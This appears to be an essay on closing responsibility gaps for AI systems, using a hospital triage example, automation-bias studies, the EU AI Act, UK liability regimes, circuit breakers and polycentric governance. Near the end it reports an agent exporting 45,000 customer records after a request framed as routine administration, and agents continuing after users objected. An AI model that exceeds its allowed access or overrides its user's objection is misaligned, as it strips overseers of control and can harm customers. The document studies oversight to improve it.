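Governments use both liability and direct oversight to manage the risks of nuclear power. International conventions make a plant's operator liable even when it is not at fault and require it to hold insurance, but they let countries cap its liability. Governments also license reactors, inspect them and can order them to shut down before anyone is hurt. Similar oversight of powerful AI would not depend on the company surviving to pay a judgment.

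Deterrence is weaker still when the harm comes from the combined actions of many parties, as when fishing companies deplete a fishery. Courts can sometimes divide damages among many companies. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed women injured by the drug DES to seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. But those companies had all allegedly sold a defective drug, whereas the fishing companies have broken no rule. A legislature would first have to limit how much each company may catch, and someone would have to measure the fish stocks and enforce the limits.

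## Giving someone both the responsibility and the means of control

Suppose the hospital responds to the woman's injury by appointing an AI safety officer. If the officer only signs a statement every three months that the triage model is safe, the hospital will have someone to blame, but the next patient like her will wait just as long. The appointment would do more good if the officer received a weekly list of low-scoring patients who turned out to be seriously ill, could change the alarm threshold, and had trial results showing how many extra alarms each threshold would produce. The officer would then know the state of the system, have the authority to change it, and be able to predict the effects of a change, all of which control requires. Any proposal for closing a responsibility gap can be judged by whether it provides more of these or only names someone as responsible.

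*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to companies that use AI to write software. If the person responsible could not see what was happening, halt it or intervene in time, the company has assigned responsibility based on who was closest to the failure. It can either move the responsibility to someone who already has those powers or give them to the person it holds responsible.

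### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out exactly what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of it by extending Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control from one person's mind to a whole socio-technical system. It sets two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

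The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those facts or reasons were different. In one example, a program seems to tell wolves from huskies but relies on the snow in the background, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The hospital staff want the most dangerously ill patients seen first. The triage system usually puts them first, because a higher fever or a faster pulse raises the score. But the woman's infection could have been twice as dangerous without changing her score, as long as it showed no more of the usual signs. For patients like her, the system fails to track the staff's reasons.

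Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the required degree of reliability to context, so the condition does not specify how many such patients are too many. It does allow for remedies other than a better model. They suggest that self-driving cars could have their own lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a second check after two hours would help the hospital respond to dangers that the score misses.

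The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the machine and another to accept the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. The vendor and the manager could easily be in the same position. The vendor may know how often the model underrates sick patients but consider patient care the hospital's responsibility, while the manager may accept responsibility for patient care but believe that a patient with no alarm can wait.

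The hospital could appear to fix this by sending the manager on a half-day course about the model's error rates and having her sign a form accepting responsibility for triage. She would understand the system and know that people may blame her for it, but she still could not change the threshold or hire another nurse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not be satisfied, because they want people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm. But their formal wording mentions only understanding, so a regulator who copied it into a checklist might pass the hospital.

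The hospital's records might not reveal the problem either. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that a log entry of a person overriding a system cannot by itself show whether that person exercised real judgement. Tracking is harder to fake, because an inspector can run the records of past patients with hidden infections through the system and see how long they would have waited.

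### Taking responsibility voluntarily

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed closing the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons by having a senior commander agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that nobody can become blameworthy by agreeing to it. Blaming the commander is unfair unless she has done something wrong, and in that case she would deserve blame even without the agreement.

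In Kiener's view, people can instead make themselves answerable, much as promising a friend a lift to the airport creates a new duty. Someone who helped to build or use an AI system can do this even after it has caused harm. They then owe the victim an explanation, and perhaps an apology and an effort to prevent the harm from happening again. A stranger cannot do this, because they have nothing to explain and their offer might insult the victim. Kiener admits that nobody may volunteer, so an organisation might have to make answerability a condition of certain jobs.

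Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, whether or not they volunteered to or were at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. That is plausible for the duty to answer, which all four parties in the hospital could have, but it would not show that any of them deserves blame.

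In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) also thinks that people can have such duties without volunteering. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but they ought to apologise and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls their relation to the child's behaviour moral entanglement, which arises when someone cannot say exactly where their own agency ends and another's begins. Software developers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data and decide when its training is complete.

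Goetze holds that entanglement creates stronger duties when the connection is more central to a person's identity. This works well for parents but less well for developers, since an engineer who thinks of the work as just a job would owe the injured woman less than a colleague who loves it. How much each contributed to the model seems a better guide to what they owe.

Suppose the vendor's lead engineer visits the woman, explains why the model gave her a score of 64, and apologises. She now has someone who owes her answers, and the engineer would be wrong to stop returning her calls. That may matter more to her than money. But the model will still give the next similar patient a 64, and the alarm will still sound only at 70. A promise to prevent this from happening again helps only if the engineer can retrain the model or persuade the integrator to change the threshold. A manager who made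 the same promise without those powers would be volunteering to be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they could not prevent.

### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. The act classes AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk, and these duties will apply to it from December 2027.

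*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the EU's AI Act with Article 22 of its data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation might hope to satisfy Article 22 with an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends, but Article 14 requires effective oversight. On paper, Article 14 therefore gives overseers both the responsibility and the means of control, but experiments show that people find it hard to use the powers it gives them.

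*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice to which the researchers had added serious errors. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they were free to ignore its advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be due to good advice raising scores rather than bad advice lowering them.

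Overseers may also miss discrimination if they look only at individual decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 bank and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from either a fair program or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever program it came from. This is not so surprising, because discrimination is often visible only as a pattern across many decisions, and a recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable. Someone who could compare the program's rejection rates for men and women would have a better chance of noticing. The program's design also mattered. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair program reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

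To study how people check an AI agent's work, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. The automatic checks still passed, but the researchers had told participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

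More skilled programmers did better, but people who often delegated work to AI agents did not. A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it may be partly chance. If it holds up, a reliable system will be hard to oversee because people will rarely see the failures that prompt them to look closely.

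Better information can help people judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing how far to trust the advice, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. But more information does not always improve judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The traffic light may have worked better because it showed doctors which advice to check more carefully.

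An overseer who notices a mistake may still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded as routine administration. No one had to approve the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had gone. The most common failure of intervention involving less autonomous agents, accounting for 25 of 42 cases, was that the agent carried on after its user had objected. These are reported incidents, so they do not show how often agents ignore people.

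Baum and colleagues conclude that people should do more of their oversight before an agent acts. They imagine a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, and a monthly review might come after the agent had sent unpublished results to a journalist. She should therefore set its rules and values in advance, specify when it must ask her, and use its records to revise those instructions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for drone swarms in emergencies, where people would decide the purpose and limits of a mission but not every movement.

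Setting rules in advance lets people use their authority while they still have time to think, but it requires them to predict more. A group leader, for example, has to foresee that a journalist might ask about unpublished work. The best rules require less prediction. The rule "Nobody waits more than two hours without a nurse looking at them" protects patients even when no one anticipated their illness.

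### Companies and managers with named duties

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every car approved to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives. This company, probably the car's manufacturer or software developer, must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the car safe. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding.

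The act gives the responsibility to the party with the most control. The company can collect data from all its cars and change their software, and the government can order it to make changes or suspend its authorisation. It is harder to match responsibility with control when the car asks its user to take over. The user becomes responsible again when the time allowed runs out, even though they may have been reading a book a minute earlier. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Each company will also be responsible only for its own cars. If cars from five companies avoid a traffic jam by turning into the same narrow street, they may block it even though each is driving perfectly.

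After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can take action against the manager in charge of the area where the breach happened for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

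The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators involved, evaluated the system in 2020. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey did not measure whether banks had fewer failures.

A named role can lead to better control, as a case at TSB shows. When the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, many of them had trouble using their accounts, some for weeks. In 2023 the regulator fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the new system. He could have demanded better evidence that the supplier was ready without understanding every line of the software, and other managers now have a strong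 personal reason to demand such evidence. A named role works less well when nobody in the organisation could obtain the missing information, because the manager can then only collect documents to show that they tried.

### Identifiers, circuit breakers and slower systems

An identifier for an AI agent helps people trace the agent to its owner after an accident, as a number plate does for a car, but does not restrain the agent. It adds control if someone can also revoke it and websites and payment services then refuse to deal with the agent.

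Logs provide information about a system's state, but only if someone reads them in time. Solozobov warns that this evidence becomes fragmented when agents pass work between companies. A job number that stayed with a task across companies would help investigators put the records back together. It would also let them trace much innocent activity, so someone would have to decide who may see the records.

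Circuit breakers need much less information than most forms of control. American stock exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. The 7 per cent limit halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. The two limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the market closed early on two of the first four days. The authorities then abandoned the rule. Separate breakers can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times,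 and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Designers of circuit breakers for AI agents would therefore need to test how agents behave as they approach a limit, and what happens when some agents stop while others continue.

Slowing a system down gives people more time to steer it. In the toy system, where a deviation doubles at each step and no correction can exceed 8, a deviation of 3 grows beyond control unless somebody acts within one step. If a speed limit reduces the growth to 20 per cent a step, the largest correction can hold a deviation of up to 40, because 1.2 × 40 − 8 = 40. A deviation that starts at 3 reaches 38.5 after 14 steps, so the same person with the same powers has 14 steps to respond instead of one.

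Loosening the connections between components also gives people more time to respond to problems. If each firm in the network of purchasing agents kept a month's supply of the medicine, one late delivery would not set off a wave of urgent orders. But holding stock costs money, and a firm that adopts such measures alone may lose business, so someone usually has to impose them on every firm.

### One controller or many

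On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single air traffic controller at the Swiss company Skyguide was working at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines. German controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him. The aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller, who did not know this, had told the first crew to descend, and they followed his instruction.

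Two years later, a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic company, including managers. The controller had not designed the night shift or chosen when to do the maintenance, though he was the obvious person to blame.

Central control failed at Überlingen because the one person with authority had too little information. Adding controllers did not help by itself, because the people in Karlsruhe had the information but could not use it. The automatic system and the controller also gave opposite instructions. Aviation authorities later clarified that a crew must follow the automatic system if the two conflict, so that each aircraft's crew can rely on what the other will do.

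A single controller for a large network of AI agents could be overloaded in the same way, and would also hold dangerous power. Whoever could halt every agent in an economy could use that power against competitors or political opponents, and others would try to bribe, hack or replace the controller.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric governance, in which no single body is in charge. Her doctoral research examined a groundwater basin near Los Angeles where cities and companies were pumping so much that seawater was seeping in. No one owned the whole basin. Some users went to court, the court asked a state agency to measure the supply, and in the 1950s most users agreed to pump less. A court-appointed watermaster then publicly reported how much each user took. The measurements showed users the state of the basin, the court gave their agreement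 authority, and the reports let each user predict that the others would comply.

Ostrom later found that lasting arrangements of this kind tend to have clear membership, good monitoring, penalties that start small and cheap ways to settle disputes. For AI agents, identifiers and logs could provide clear membership and good monitoring. But people can copy an agent in seconds, and a market can collapse before anyone can meet to respond, whereas wells stay in one place and aquifers take years to run dry. Polycentric governance is therefore better suited to setting rules and limits than to handling emergencies.

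When several controllers have overlapping powers, each may also leave a problem to the others, as might happen if the hospital, the vendor and a regulator all received reports of missed infections and could all suspend the triage model. The teams of AI agents that built the sepsis program did better with a single safety lead than when every coder had the same duty. The three bodies could keep their powers but agree on the order in which they act. For example, if the manager did not respond to a cluster of missed infections within 24 hours, the vendor might have to suspend the model and tell the regulator.
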